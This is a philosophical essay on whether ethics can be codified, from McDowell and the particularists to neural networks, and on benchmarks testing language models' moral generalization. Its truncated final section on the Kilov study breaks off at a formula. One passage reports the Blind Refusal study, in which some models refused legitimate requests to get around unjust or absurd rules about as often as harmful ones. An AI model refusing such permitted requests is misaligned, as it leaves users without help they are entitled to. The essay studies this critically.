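Selim Berker argues that particularists face a worse problem, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Particularists hold that no finite expression captures how the reasons in a situation combine to make an act right or wrong. But for a reason to "count in favor" of an act seems to mean that it contributes to making the act right, and it is hard to explain what a contribution is if we can say nothing general about how contributions combine.

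Some of the dispute has moved from whether moral principles are finite to whether people could manage them. In *Principled Ethics*, McKeever and Ridge reject five versions of particularism, including the claim that "any finite set of moral principles" will miss some moral truths. They think that wise people can spot what matters only if the list of relevant considerations is manageable. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) doubts that it is. Promises alone require several qualifications. Keeping a promise counts in favor of an act unless somebody forced you to make it, but a forced promise not to harm innocent people still counts. A promise doesn't count if it was to strangle a neighbor's cat, if the other person has asked you not to keep it, or perhaps if it was a foolish promise to yourself.

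Tsu also argues that almost anything can matter morally, including yellow shoelaces, if you promised your girlfriend that you'd wear them. This threatens codes less than it seems to, because a short rule like "keep your promises" covers the shoelaces and endlessly many other things without mentioning them. Tsu replies that a tired man committed to keeping promises may still fail to notice his shoelaces, but then he has overlooked something the rule covers.

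Several philosophers accept principles that people can state but not apply mechanically. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, the act is wrong," where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one here. Lance and Little hold that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which don't include a game where deception is part of the fun. The nurse can use either version only if she can already tell whether anything overrides honesty tonight, or whether the conditions are normal. Dancy would go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible view is that there may be some true principles, but they are at best "crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

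### Weighing the danger or not seeing it

Whether McDowell's conclusion follows may depend on what he takes virtue to be. In a 2017 chapter, Tsu sorts conceptions of virtue by the role rules play in a virtuous person's reasoning. On the *absolute* conception, a rule such as "lying is wrong" settles the matter. On the *pro tanto* conception ("to that extent"), lying always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On the *prima facie* conception ("at first sight"), a rule gives only a first impression, which may disappear on a closer look, as when the lie turns out to be a move in a game of bluff. There is also a *particularist* conception.

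In their *Introduction* to *Virtue's Reasons*, the book that contains the chapter, Birondo and Braun report Tsu's view that McDowell's account fits only the prima facie and particularist conceptions. McDowell's argument therefore does not rule out the other two, and virtue might be a matter of following rules. Timpe and Eekhoff (2018), in their review of the book, put the conclusion more cautiously, saying that it is too soon to call virtue as such uncodifiable.

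McDowell has a special conception of virtue. He thinks that when a courageous person stands her ground, the danger is *silenced*, meaning that in that situation it gives her no reason to run, rather than a reason outweighed by her reasons for staying. If she had to weigh the danger, he argues, nothing would distinguish courage from mere self-control. Many people would disagree and say that a brave firefighter's risk of death counts heavily against going in, even when she ought to go.

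But giving up silencing doesn't produce a code. On the pro tanto conception, the rules against lying and against causing needless grief both apply to the nurse, and neither determines which matters more tonight. To get a verdict mechanically, the manager would have to add weights that gave the right answer for every resident on every evening, which looks no easier than writing rules without exceptions. The absolute conception would give a verdict directly, but cases like that of the woman who asks after her husband make absolute rules hard to believe.

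### What right acts have in common

Particularists also have to explain how anyone learns ethics. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong, and then judges acts she has never come across. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this fact to argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from how our verdicts change as we learn more facts. We learn that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

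The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their argument in steps. Two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. So if N₁ is a complete non-moral description of a right act and its circumstances, every act that fits N₁ is right, and the same goes for N₂, N₃ and so on:

If *x* is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …, then *x* is right.

The list may be endless, so nobody could learn it entry by entry. Since people do learn to use the word "right," the entries on the list must share a finite pattern that learners pick up. A statement connecting that pattern with rightness is a moral principle, so moral principles exist.

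In 1979, McDowell questioned whether people learn ethics by working out a universal formula. A teacher goes through a few examples, with some talk about why each was the thing to do, and the pupil then goes on to others. That is remarkable, but McDowell thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil had guessed such a formula without being told it. Jay Garfield adds that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, so somebody should have stated it by now. Grammar gives us good reason to doubt that a learnable pattern would be so easy to state, since speakers can hear at once that a sentence is wrong, but linguists still haven't written down everything those speakers know.

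Dancy replies that people can learn a word without finding anything common to all the things it applies to. They may learn what a typical bird is like and count other creatures as birds if they are similar enough. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, cites experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in which people took longer to recognize that penguins are birds than that robins are, as this theory would predict.

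But "similar enough" can be a pattern too. Suppose that right acts have seven typical features and that any four are enough. This rule fits in one short sentence, even though it allows 64 combinations of features. Tsu objects that a list of alternatives can't explain why some examples are more typical than others. That is true of a list, but counting the features does explain it, since a typical example has all seven. The prototype theory may well describe how people learn, but it doesn't show that what they learn can't be stated in finite terms.

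McDowell suggests, more radically, that the things people call right may have nothing in common that could be stated in non-moral terms. If this *shapelessness* claim is true, someone who ignored the point of the word "right" could study any number of right acts and still not know which other acts were right. Tsu gives the example of a man, no longer young, who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. To a Chinese observer, this is an act of filial piety. An outsider might watch it several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not know what was pious about them.

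Tsu's other example is jade. The word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, yet people use it consistently. This shows that consistent use doesn't require a single underlying feature. But jade isn't really shapeless, because a chemist with no interest in jewelry could identify both minerals. "Weed" is a better comparison. Dandelions, brambles and oak seedlings share no botanical feature that distinguishes them from welcome plants, and nobody could extend the list without knowing what gardeners want.

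Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people could so consistently apply a word to what is really "a mess." They argue that words apply because of how things are, and that people who defend abortion but oppose infanticide have to explain how the two differ. Tsu replies that what counts as a mess depends on how similarity is measured, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't supplied a measure.

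This seems right. The examples alone don't settle how to judge a new case, just as the promise cases fitted four different rules. If people still agree about a new case, the acts may share a pattern, but the people may also tend to extend examples in the same way. The pattern argument establishes that learners and cases must suit each other, but not that the cases would look alike to a learner with different interests.

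The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong version of shapelessness. On the weak version, the meaning of "right" doesn't include any non-moral pattern. This rules out only principles that are true by definition, so someone might still discover a pattern by studying right acts, as chemists discovered what water is. On the strong version, there is no such pattern to discover. Analyzing moral words couldn't establish this, because it is a claim about all the acts that are in fact right.

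### Is a trained network a code?

A language model computes its verdict on the nurse by arithmetic. Once trained, the model is a finite list of numbers with instructions for combining them, and in principle the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next word. Many systems then choose a word partly at random, but that step is also mechanical, so a patient person with no moral sense could do the whole calculation on paper.

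Nobody wrote a neural network's rules. Even a small model like talkie has 13 billion parameters, and no sentence about widows or lies appears among them. If the model gives a bad answer, there is no clause to find and cross out. A case can be new to a written code because its authors didn't foresee it. A network has no such authors, so the nearest equivalent is a case unlike its training data.

Philosophers were arguing about networks and moral rules long before chatbots existed. As Tsu recounts, Paul Churchland held that the brain is itself a network, which groups cases around typical examples even though no feature is common to them all, and so doesn't judge by hard and fast rules. Andy Clark agreed about the brain but defended "summary" rules, which condense past judgments so that people can solve problems together. In Clark's example, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school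 events involving physical closeness to boys, while the head teacher wants to let the girl decide. Clark thinks they can't begin to discuss it until each side states its principles. Tsu replies that they could tell stories instead. Either way, they need something they can say to each other, which a list of 13 billion numbers doesn't give them.

Whether a network is a code therefore depends on what a code is for. Three senses of "codifiable" are worth separating:

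- Ethics is *computable* if some finite function, mechanically applied, gives the right verdict on every case.
- It is *statable* if people can put it into principles that they can understand and use to reach those verdicts.
- It is *learnable* if a learner can go from a limited number of examples to the right verdict on new cases.

Computability is a weak requirement. Suppose that descriptions of cases are at most 200 words long and use a vocabulary of 100,000 words. There are then about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, nearly all of them gibberish. If each sensible one has a right verdict, a finite table of all the verdicts exists in the mathematical sense, which is enough to make the verdicts computable, although the table would have vastly more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides refuse to call such a list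 a set of principles, partly because it explains nothing. If descriptions can be any length, ethics could be uncomputable, because there are more ways to assign verdicts to infinitely many descriptions than there are possible computer programs, but this doesn't show that it is.

| | Computable? | Statable? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell's argument | left open | denied | accepted for people |
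| Holism about reasons | left open | left open, if the principles allow for context | left open |
| Particularism as Berker reads it | denied | denied | accepted for people |
| Pattern argument | accepted | not shown, since the pattern may be too complex to state | accepted for people |
| Weak shapelessness | left open | denied only for principles true by definition | left open |
| Strong shapelessness | denied, unless a bare list will do | denied in non-moral terms | left open |

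McDowell's argument is about codes that people draw up. The entry for him under "computable" still needs some defense, since he writes that a person's view can't be captured in "any universal formula," which might seem to exclude a network's function too. But he allows that knowledge of a physiological mechanism could give us good scientific grounds for predicting what someone will do, and denies only that such a mechanism explains what it is to go on in the same way. To illustrate this, he imagines a pupil who correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004 but feels that sheer habit has taken over from his reason.

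So a network that matched a kind person's verdict every time would not refute McDowell, but it would refute the uncodifiability thesis if its arithmetic counted as a "set of rules." A defender can avoid this by counting only rules that people can state and use, but then the thesis gives no reason to expect a machine to fail. Showing that no machine could get ethics right would require a different argument, such as one for strong shapelessness.

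Even if a network did very well on new cases, its success would be weaker evidence against strong shapelessness than it might appear, because its input already reflects moral concerns. Letters to an advice columnist are full of words like "bullied" and "betrayed," which sort events by their moral importance. Kilov and colleagues had such language removed from their stories, but "guest," "promise" and "grandmother's favorite dish" also reflect what people care about. A strict test would describe the care home only in terms of moving bodies and sound waves, and the nurse wouldn't know what to do from that description either.

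## Which kind of novelty the uncodifiability arguments concern

A trainee at the care home spends a week watching an experienced nurse. The nurse tells one resident the truth about a missed visit, lets another keep believing it is 1974, changes the subject with a third, and briefly explains why afterwards. In the second week, the trainee is alone with a resident who asks who is feeding her dog, which died in the spring. The trainee hasn't seen a case quite like this, but she will probably do something the nurse would approve of.

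People who say that judgment, unlike rules, extends to new cases may mean cases like the dog, which are new to the trainee but familiar to the nurse, or cases like Shriya's promise, which are new to everybody. A good argument that judgment extends to the first kind of case may give no support to the claim that it extends to the second.

### New to the learner

McDowell explains successes like the trainee's by "common human nature and shared forms of life." Cavell includes in a form of life what people find funny, outrageous or fulfilling. When people share this background, a few examples and some talk can change a person's sense of which situations are alike. The lessons depend on the many ways the trainee and the nurse were alike before they began. Both have lost someone, for example, and both have heard comforting lies.

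Cavell finds it "terrifying" that human understanding rests on nothing more than our shared practices. McDowell's cure for this fear is to stop trying to look at those practices from outside. A manager deciding whether to let a machine answer the residents' questions will find that advice harder to follow, because the manager must assess a learner that may itself be outside them.

McDowell was writing about people, but his explanation suggests an argument about machines:

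1. Any set of examples fits many different ways of going on.
2. People mostly go on in the same way because they share a nature and a form of life.
3. A machine has no human body, childhood or neighbors.
4. So the fact that people go on correctly from examples is no reason to expect that a machine will.

The promise table, in which four rules fitted the same six cases, illustrates the first step. The conclusion doesn't rule out a machine that generalizes as people do, but it means that anyone who expects one needs a different explanation from McDowell's.

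Human text might show a language model how people extend their concepts to new cases. Its training text includes a long record of arguments about whether anyone can steal electricity, whether copying a song is theft, and whether reading a stranger's every post counts as stalking. In each argument, some people objected that the new case wasn't really the same thing and others explained why it was. This gives a model more to learn from than a week of examples or ten thousand bare cases marked "right" and "wrong." By learning to predict such arguments, it can learn something about which extensions people accept, as well as where the words have already been used. Much of what people write down also consists of jokes, rebukes and apologies, which are much of what Cavell had in mind.

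A comparison with color makes the reply look weaker. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith 2006) discusses Gareth Evans's view that things look alike because of how people experience them, so only a creature that can experience them that way can grasp the likeness. Someone blind from birth can learn that blood and tomatoes are red, and can guess that the next fire engine will be. But she can't see what color an unlabeled piece of cloth is. If moral likeness works the same way, a model might know which acts people call cruel and still be unable to classify an act that nobody has yet labeled.

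But people who bring a case to a language model have already partly interpreted it, so the case isn't much like unlabeled cloth. Someone who tells the model about the dog has decided that the death matters and the breed doesn't, and so supplies part of the sensitivity the model may lack. A model that monitored the residents' rooms by camera and had to detect for itself that someone needed comforting would get less help.

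Evans also thought that a remark about likeness counts as a judgment only if the speaker will withdraw it when nobody else can see what she means. The trainee gets this kind of correction all day, often just from the nurse's expression. A model gets it in post-training, when people rank its answers, and from users who object. This correction is less rich than what a person gets growing up, though it comes from many more people. People can test whether text and correction together are enough by giving a model cases that are new to it but familiar to them.

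### The promise to water the geraniums

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, think that even a machine that generalized well would lack practical wisdom. They grant, for the sake of argument, that developers could train a system on many praiseworthy decisions until it consistently met people's expectations in novel circumstances. The system would have learned which response is probably proper in a given kind of circumstance. They call this "nice teenager level" morality, drawing on the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's question of what a virtuous adult has that nice adolescents lack. A wise adult can also tell when to break a rule, and which of two values matters more on a particular occasion.

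In one of Groff and Symons's examples, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is at a conference. Then you get the chance to hear the rock band Primus, which you have wanted to do all your life, but you would have to stay away overnight. At least some adults would forgive you for going. An adolescent might be unable to rank the two considerations and insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect a trained system to be just as unable to rank them.

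Their main reason is a regress. Suppose developers train a system on some examples of respect for persons and others of fairness, and the two principles conflict over who gets a scarce medicine. The system would need a third set of examples to learn which principle to apply. But what it learned from that set might also conflict with something, and the system would then need to learn how to rank those too.

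A model can avoid this regress by learning from whole verdicts how to weigh considerations against each other, without a separate ranking. For example, many letters to an advice columnist involve both promises and lifelong wishes, and the columnist's verdict reflects how she weighed them. Groff and Symons had in mind systems such as Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022. Its developers trained it to follow a list of rules, and it could not settle conflicts between them.

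People would face the regress too if wisdom meant consulting further rankings. Groff and Symons avoid this by treating practical wisdom as a basic power that no description of regular behavior can capture. Since they start from this definition, it isn't surprising that they find no program has it. The only regularity they associate with practical wisdom is that it "reliably identifies the correct course of action," which a machine might also do.

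Their concession that good habits could help a system cope with novel circumstances matters more here than their conclusion. If it is right, coping with novelty isn't what distinguishes wisdom from habit. They do say that practical circumstances always change and can't be derived from a fixed set of training examples. But the case in which they expect a machine to fail, which involves a rock band and some potted plants, is a conflict between a promise and a pleasure, and people have long dealt with such conflicts.

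### How far practical wisdom reaches

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that practical wisdom extends to situations quite unlike those in which a person acquired it. In *Principled Ethics*, McKeever and Ridge use this claim to defend principles. They imagine Wanda, a wise person who visits an entirely alien culture. They think Wanda should be able to tell which of the culture's practices are right, given all the non-moral facts about it.

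In *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, Leibowitz (2014) describes McKeever and Ridge's explanation as a mental checklist. Wanda looks for every kind of fact that can be a reason, then for anything that would cancel or enable those reasons, and then for anything that would strengthen or weaken them. Finally, she finds an exceptionless principle for how the remaining reasons balance, and deduces the verdict. She can reach verdicts abroad because her list was complete when she left home. McKeever and Ridge have not produced such a list. They call their position "generalism as a regulative ideal," which roughly means that people should keep looking for the principles.

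Leibowitz objects that Wanda would need some other ability to know when to use the checklist. Leibowitz also argues that a person with an incomplete list could not gain any moral knowledge this way, yet most people have no complete list and still know that some acts are wrong. A third objection is that people can recognize that an act is dangerous without knowing everything that could make an act dangerous.

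In *A Matter of Principle*, Schroeder (2007) compares moral reasons with reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge accept that almost anything can be evidence for something, and almost anything can undermine it. People still know a great deal, so knowledge doesn't seem to require a short list of possible reasons.

Schroeder also doubts that Wanda is possible. McKeever and Ridge hold that anyone who isn't a moral sceptic has to accept practical wisdom as they describe it. But rejecting scepticism only requires holding that someone has some moral knowledge, which doesn't imply that anyone could judge correctly in any completely new circumstances. Schroeder finds their appeal to fiction more persuasive, and readers do judge characters in worlds where nobody has lived. However, novelists choose which facts to mention, and Wilkes objected to the story of people who split like amoebas because the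 storyteller had left out the facts that a judge would need.

Leibowitz prefers to think of moral judgment as a skill, like riding a motorcycle off-road. A skilled rider has no trouble on slightly different ground. On very unfamiliar ground, she should do better than a beginner and perhaps learn faster. If the ground is radically different, she may need a new skill, which takes practice as well as information. If a supercomputer told Wanda the location of every particle in the alien world, she would have all the physical facts, but Leibowitz doubts that she could tell from them what anyone ought to do.

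He also imagines Wendy, whose moral judgments are as reliable as Wanda's at home and in similar places, but who can't form any in a radically alien environment. He sees no clear reason to deny that Wendy is wise. That seems right, since we don't call someone a poor judge of horses because she can't judge animals she has never encountered.

Wanda's case is less extreme than it sounds, because she can watch the alien culture's residents and find out why something she did offended them. If they are human, they have lived with their problems for generations, so those problems are new to Wanda but not to human experience. In that respect she resembles the trainee with the dog.

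Nobody has dealt with copied people before, so nobody can learn from others' experience how to handle Shriya's promise. A motorcyclist learns partly by falling off. A society with copied people might learn in a similar way from an angry audience, a resentful copy or a swindler who finds a loophole, but none of these will appear until the copies do. If moral judgment is a skill, the first people to live with copies will start without that practice.

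### Principles that permit exceptions

Principles might still help them, even if no list of exceptionless ones exists. Väyrynen, in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, argues that "lying is wrong" can be a true and useful principle although it has exceptions. He asks why a fact counts as a reason, and calls whatever makes it one its *normative basis*. In simplified form, the principle about lying is:

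The fact that *x* is a lie is a reason not to do *x* when, and because, *x* has the property *P*.

He gives two toy theories about *P*. On the first, lying is wrong because it damages the useful practice of trusting what people say. On the second, it is wrong because we owe the listener the truth. Either theory can explain why players may lie in the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun without lying. On the first theory, they may lie because the lies may do no damage outside the game, and on the second, because the players have agreed to them.

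A person doesn't need a complete account of *P* to use such a principle. Väyrynen thinks a partial grasp can guide her reliably within a certain range of cases, perhaps including some novel ones. That range widens as she understands the basis more accurately.

His principles also don't depend on how often the exceptions occur. In a world like that of the *Mad Max* films, most killings might be necessary self-defense. The principle against killing would still be true there, and would explain why most of the killings were exceptions. A learner that had only noticed how often killing was wrong would misjudge killings in that world, but one that had learned why it is wrong might not.

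The approach partly resolves the case of Shriya's lectures. If promises bind because other people rely on them, either woman can give the lectures, provided the audience doesn't mind which of them comes. If a promise instead binds because the promiser has given someone a say over what she herself will do, it matters whether both women inherited that commitment, and the audience's indifference doesn't settle the question. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion about ordinary promises, so people have seldom had to choose between them.

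Hedged principles can therefore explain how someone like Wendy judges well across a wide range of situations. They are less helpful in a case that is new to human experience if it is the first in which rival accounts of the basis imply different verdicts. Väyrynen expects people with different accounts to disagree in such cases. He describes *reflective equilibrium* as one possible way to make progress, in which people revise their principles, their judgments about cases and their other beliefs until these fit together. That is reasonable advice, but people who start from different judgments may reach different conclusions.

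### When people's responses diverge

If people rely on shared responses to extend their judgments from old cases to new ones, they can do so only as far as they share those responses. McDowell describes the sharing as partial. He denies that there must be a hidden formula that would settle a hard case in which two people have run out of arguments. He also denies that, without a formula, there is nothing to get right and people simply have to decide what to say. Someone who thinks the other person "isn't seeing it" can describe the case in another way, or remind her what the concept is for.

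This is convincing for two nurses who disagree about whether it was unkind to tell the widow the truth. They agree about many other unkind acts and about the point of kindness, so each can appeal to that agreement. But two people who disagree about Shriya's lectures may also disagree about the point of promising, and if they do, reminding each other of it won't help.

The dispute over brain death was partly like this. Doctors in different countries could all see that the patient was warm and would never wake, but people disagreed about which fact mattered. Committees and legislatures eventually had to decide, at least in part, what would count as death. McDowell resists describing hard cases as calls for a creative decision. But that description fits some cases with a missing presupposition quite well, even though the decision can still be better or worse.

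Disagreement between people's judgments is a serious problem for anyone who contrasts judgment with rules in unprecedented cases. McDowell explains why people's judgments usually agree without a code, but where they disagree, his explanation gives no reason to expect judgment to do better than a code. In the 1950s, Schwab judged that a breathing body could be dead, while an Arkansas court relied on a dictionary definition to conclude that it could not. Schwab's answer looks farsighted now partly because many communities later adopted it.

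### Counterexamples to both readings

Suppose someone claims that rules fail, and judgment becomes necessary, when a case is new. Neither sense of "new" makes this true.

A code can fail on a case that isn't new to the model or to human experience, such as the widow who asks after her husband.

A case can be new in both senses without needing subtle judgment. Suppose that somebody copies Shriya and tortures the copy for fun. Nobody has lived with such a case, and it is probably also new to talkie, whose training text is meant to stop at 1930. The verdict is still easy, since it follows directly from a crude rule against torturing anyone for fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ravi Thakral's suggestion that the principle against torturing babies just for fun may have no exceptions, like the rule that bishops in chess move diagonally.

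Calling the case "torture" implies that the copy can suffer, and someone who doubted that would not find the case easy. But their doubt is about what the copy feels. If we suppose that she feels what Shriya would feel, hardly anyone needs to know more about copying before condemning the torturer.

Someone who thinks the philosophers mean "new to the learner" can reply that they never meant novelty to pick out the difficult cases. McDowell's subject is the gap between what a teacher says and what the pupil can then do. Nearly everything the trainee meets after her first week will differ from what she saw during it. She will mostly cope, but a machine that took the nurse's remarks as a complete set of rules would not. On this defense, the philosophers use ordinary examples because even ordinary life includes cases that no lesson covers. This is a good defense, and it supports a contrast between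 understanding a lesson and taking it literally, but it doesn't imply that judgment can handle cases in which no teacher knows the answer.

The best defense of the reading "new to humanity" starts from what happens after a code fails. The manager could repair her code because she already knew what the nurse should have said to the widow. In Shriya's case, there is no agreed answer to add. McDowell writes that uncodifiability rules out ranking our concerns "in advance of all the predicaments with which life may confront one." New predicaments keep arriving, such as those raised by ventilators and frozen embryos, so people writing a code can never know that they have covered them all, as they might if the number were fixed.

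This helps to explain why no code is final, but not why the rule about lying fails tonight. It also gives judgment an advantage over a fixed code, since a judge can wait until she sees the case. A legislature that regularly amends its code has much the same advantage, though, and either could get the new case wrong.

### Unsettled likeness

An example from Dancy suggests a third way for a case to be new. As Smith reports it, two architects have each designed a house and a block of flats, and the question is whether the two houses are more alike than the two blocks of flats. Someone could know everything about the four buildings and list every similarity without having answered the question. Some similarities are more telling than others, and Dancy thinks people can know which are the most telling even though they have no method for finding out.

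On the third view, a case is new when it is unsettled which earlier cases it resembles in the ways that matter. Shriya's lectures are new in this sense, because her promise is like a joint debt in some ways and like a marriage vow in others. The tortured copy's case is not new, because she is like every other victim in the way that matters most. People have eaten octopus since ancient times, but Julian's dinner may still be new, because after reading his book he can no longer be sure that eating an octopus is more like eating a cod than like eating a chimpanzee.

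| Case | New to human experience? | Is it settled among people what the case resembles? | What happens to a simple rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The widow asks after her husband | no | mostly | "Never lie" gives the wrong answer |
| Someone tortures a copy for fun | yes | yes, if she can suffer | "Never torture anyone for fun" works |
| Two Shriyas remember one promise | yes | no | "Keep your promises" doesn't say who must do what |
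| Two patients need the last hospital bed | no | yes | "Save whoever needs it" doesn't choose |
| A woman considers an abortion | no | no | People disagree about which rule applies |

The widow's case shows that the likeness between two cases can be clear to one person and not to another. Most nurses see immediately that telling the widow her husband is running late is unlike lying to a patient about a diagnosis. The manager's code classes both as lies, and a trainee might be unsure whether they are alike.

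People can correct a learner who misses a likeness they agree on, whether the learner is the trainee or a model facing a case that is new only to it. When people don't agree, as with Shriya's lectures, they have no settled answer for the learner to pick up. The third reading includes both original readings as special cases but avoids the counterexample of the tortured copy, because an unfamiliar being makes a case new only if what is unfamiliar about it affects what the case resembles.

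If a case is new whenever people haven't settled which earlier cases it resembles, then abortion counts as new. People have compared it to killing a child, to refusing someone the use of your body and to removing tissue, and they still disagree about which comparison is best. But it is odd to call such an old dispute new. It would be better to say that the uncodifiability arguments are about cases whose resemblance to earlier ones is unsettled, and that novelty is one common cause of this. A case can be difficult even when the resemblance is settled. Doctors choosing who gets the last hospital bed, for example, know exactly which earlier cases theirs resembles.

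For Evans, one thing objectively looks more like another if it strikes people that way. That is plausible for looks, but it is much too loose a test of moral likeness. In a slave-owning society, selling a slave's child may have struck most free people as quite unlike selling a neighbor's, and if so, they were wrong. A model trained only on their letters could learn the same mistake, which is the kind of conformism Groff and Symons expect from systems trained to match what is normal in their data. But if some of the letters came from abolitionists, the model would also have examples of people asking their readers to imagine that the child was theirs.

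The third view also does not prove that ethics is uncodifiable. Smith considers the objection that principles might specify when two cases are alike, and suggests that which similarities count depends on the context, just as holists think reasons do. A generalist can again reply that the way this varies with context may itself follow a rule.

A trained network's comparisons do follow a rule, at least in the sense that a fixed list of numbers determines how it responds to any two descriptions. A model can therefore compare Shriya's promise to other cases as readily as it can a missed housewarming, and a fluent answer doesn't show that anyone has settled what her promise resembles.

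## What tests of language models show about new moral cases

Researchers have given language models moral dilemmas held back from training, recombined the features of familiar dilemmas, and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. These experiments show how well a model's judgment holds up under different kinds of change. Almost all the cases raise problems people have long faced, so the results are mainly about cases that are new only to the model.

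Delphi, a system from 2021, learned to predict people's verdicts on everyday situations from a large collection of such verdicts called the Norm Bank. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi handled small changes to a situation better than earlier models and that many people found its answers intuitive. Critics objected that the verdicts came from a narrow section of the population and that a record of opinion was being presented as a future source of moral judgment. Delphi succeeded mostly on unseen situations of familiar kinds.

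In 2022 Jin and colleagues published MoralExceptQA, the set of cases that includes the deli queue and the blue mailbox. Its cases are new to a code, since rules like "no cutting in line" don't provide for them. The survey reports that models predicted people's verdicts better when the prompt led them through the rule's purpose and what else was at stake.

More recent models still handle exceptions poorly when a user wants help getting around a rule. *Blind Refusal*, which Seth Lazar describes in the Cosmos Institute essay, mixed requests to evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules with requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok distinguished between them just as poorly but tended to help with both, while Claude and Gemini did noticeably better. The researchers modeled the cases on real forum posts, so the predicaments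 were familiar. Lazar attributes the failures to post-training, not a lack of ability.

### Dilemmas held back from training

An and Du trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide dilemmas as a utilitarian, a duty-based ethicist or a virtue ethicist would. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy fighter who is harmless now but will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labeled killing the fighter as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the choice of the other two frameworks. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, trained the model on the first 119 and tested it on the last 50. During training, the model gained three points for choosing the labeled action and lost one for choosing the other. It could gain up to two more points for using words associated with the framework.

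On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, perhaps because the model already leaned that way, with a score of 0.586.

These scores aren't percentages of matching answers. If *s* is the share of a framework's labeled actions that the model chooses, the framework's score is

e^(*s*/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(*s*/τ) over all three frameworks)

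where τ is a constant that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that matched the utilitarian labels 80 percent of the time and each of the others 40 percent of the time would score about 0.96. An and Du also reported the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favors lucky peaks. The duty-based score fell again after its peak halfway through.

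The test dilemmas were "out of distribution" only in An and Du's loose sense, and the public collection they came from may well have been in the model's pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn how Claude applies utilitarianism and apply it the same way to more dilemmas of the same sort. That is useful if a developer wants a consistently utilitarian model, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of dilemma.

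In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort short descriptions by the moral value at stake, such as fairness or authority. In some versions of the task, its accuracy on the training examples soon approached 100 percent, but in every version it was much less accurate on unseen examples. Adding training examples barely improved its accuracy on unseen ones. On a comparison task, deciding whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy on unseen examples kept rising as the training set grew.

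They also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce moral judgments and rules of thumb. For each test situation, they split a sample of training situations into two halves, one that the model represented as more similar to the test situation and one that it represented as less similar. In at least 91 percent of the tests, the model was more inclined to give the answers paired with the more similar half. If similarity made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

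People also extend their judgments by noticing similarities, so relying on similarity isn't a fault in itself, provided the similarity is a moral one. The models gave better answers after they were trained to name the moral value before answering. But in three of four comparisons, the training situations that most influenced an answer were no more likely than before to involve the same value as the test situation. The models seem to have improved without getting better at grouping cases by moral value. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels, which are often debatable, and all three models are small by current standards.

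### Familiar values in new combinations

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, and they all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that books her next appointment might have learned that she values explanations or that she likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this kind of ambiguity, using examples that fit more than one rule, like those in the table of promises.

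Each model saw several choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was just and used informal language. The test question then swapped the styles, so that the harmless tool was informal and the just one formal, and the model had to predict which the user would choose. On average, the nine models predicted that the user would choose the tool with the preferred value 30 percent of the time and the tool with the preferred style 70 percent of the time.

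Every model scored below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, so the models were systematically following the style. Giving them forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Telling them to reason step by step lowered the score to 25 percent, and telling them explicitly to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33 percent. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones.

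The examples supported both readings equally well, so a model that followed the style made no logical mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect match between values and styles is a worst case, and that it isn't always reasonable to expect a prediction based on the value. To check their materials, they told people which value the user preferred, and those people correctly predicted 91 percent of choices. This doesn't show how often people would work out the value for themselves. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so later ones may do better.

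The test cases combined familiar features in ways that were new only relative to the examples in the prompt. Any large model's training data surely included many examples of both justice and informal language. The result is still a warning for anyone who hopes to teach a model values by showing it what people choose, because a model shown only a few choices may learn something else that happened to go with them.

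### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues compared models with people in two experiments. The first used twelve published dilemmas, including one about a doctor in a war zone with enough medicine for only one of two patients. The second used the twelve unpublished stories that include Julian's octopus dinner. These stories mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They judged, among other things, which answer better identified what mattered morally.

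The results take the form of a number β for each model, from which one can calculate how often assessors should prefer its answer to an ordinary person's:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

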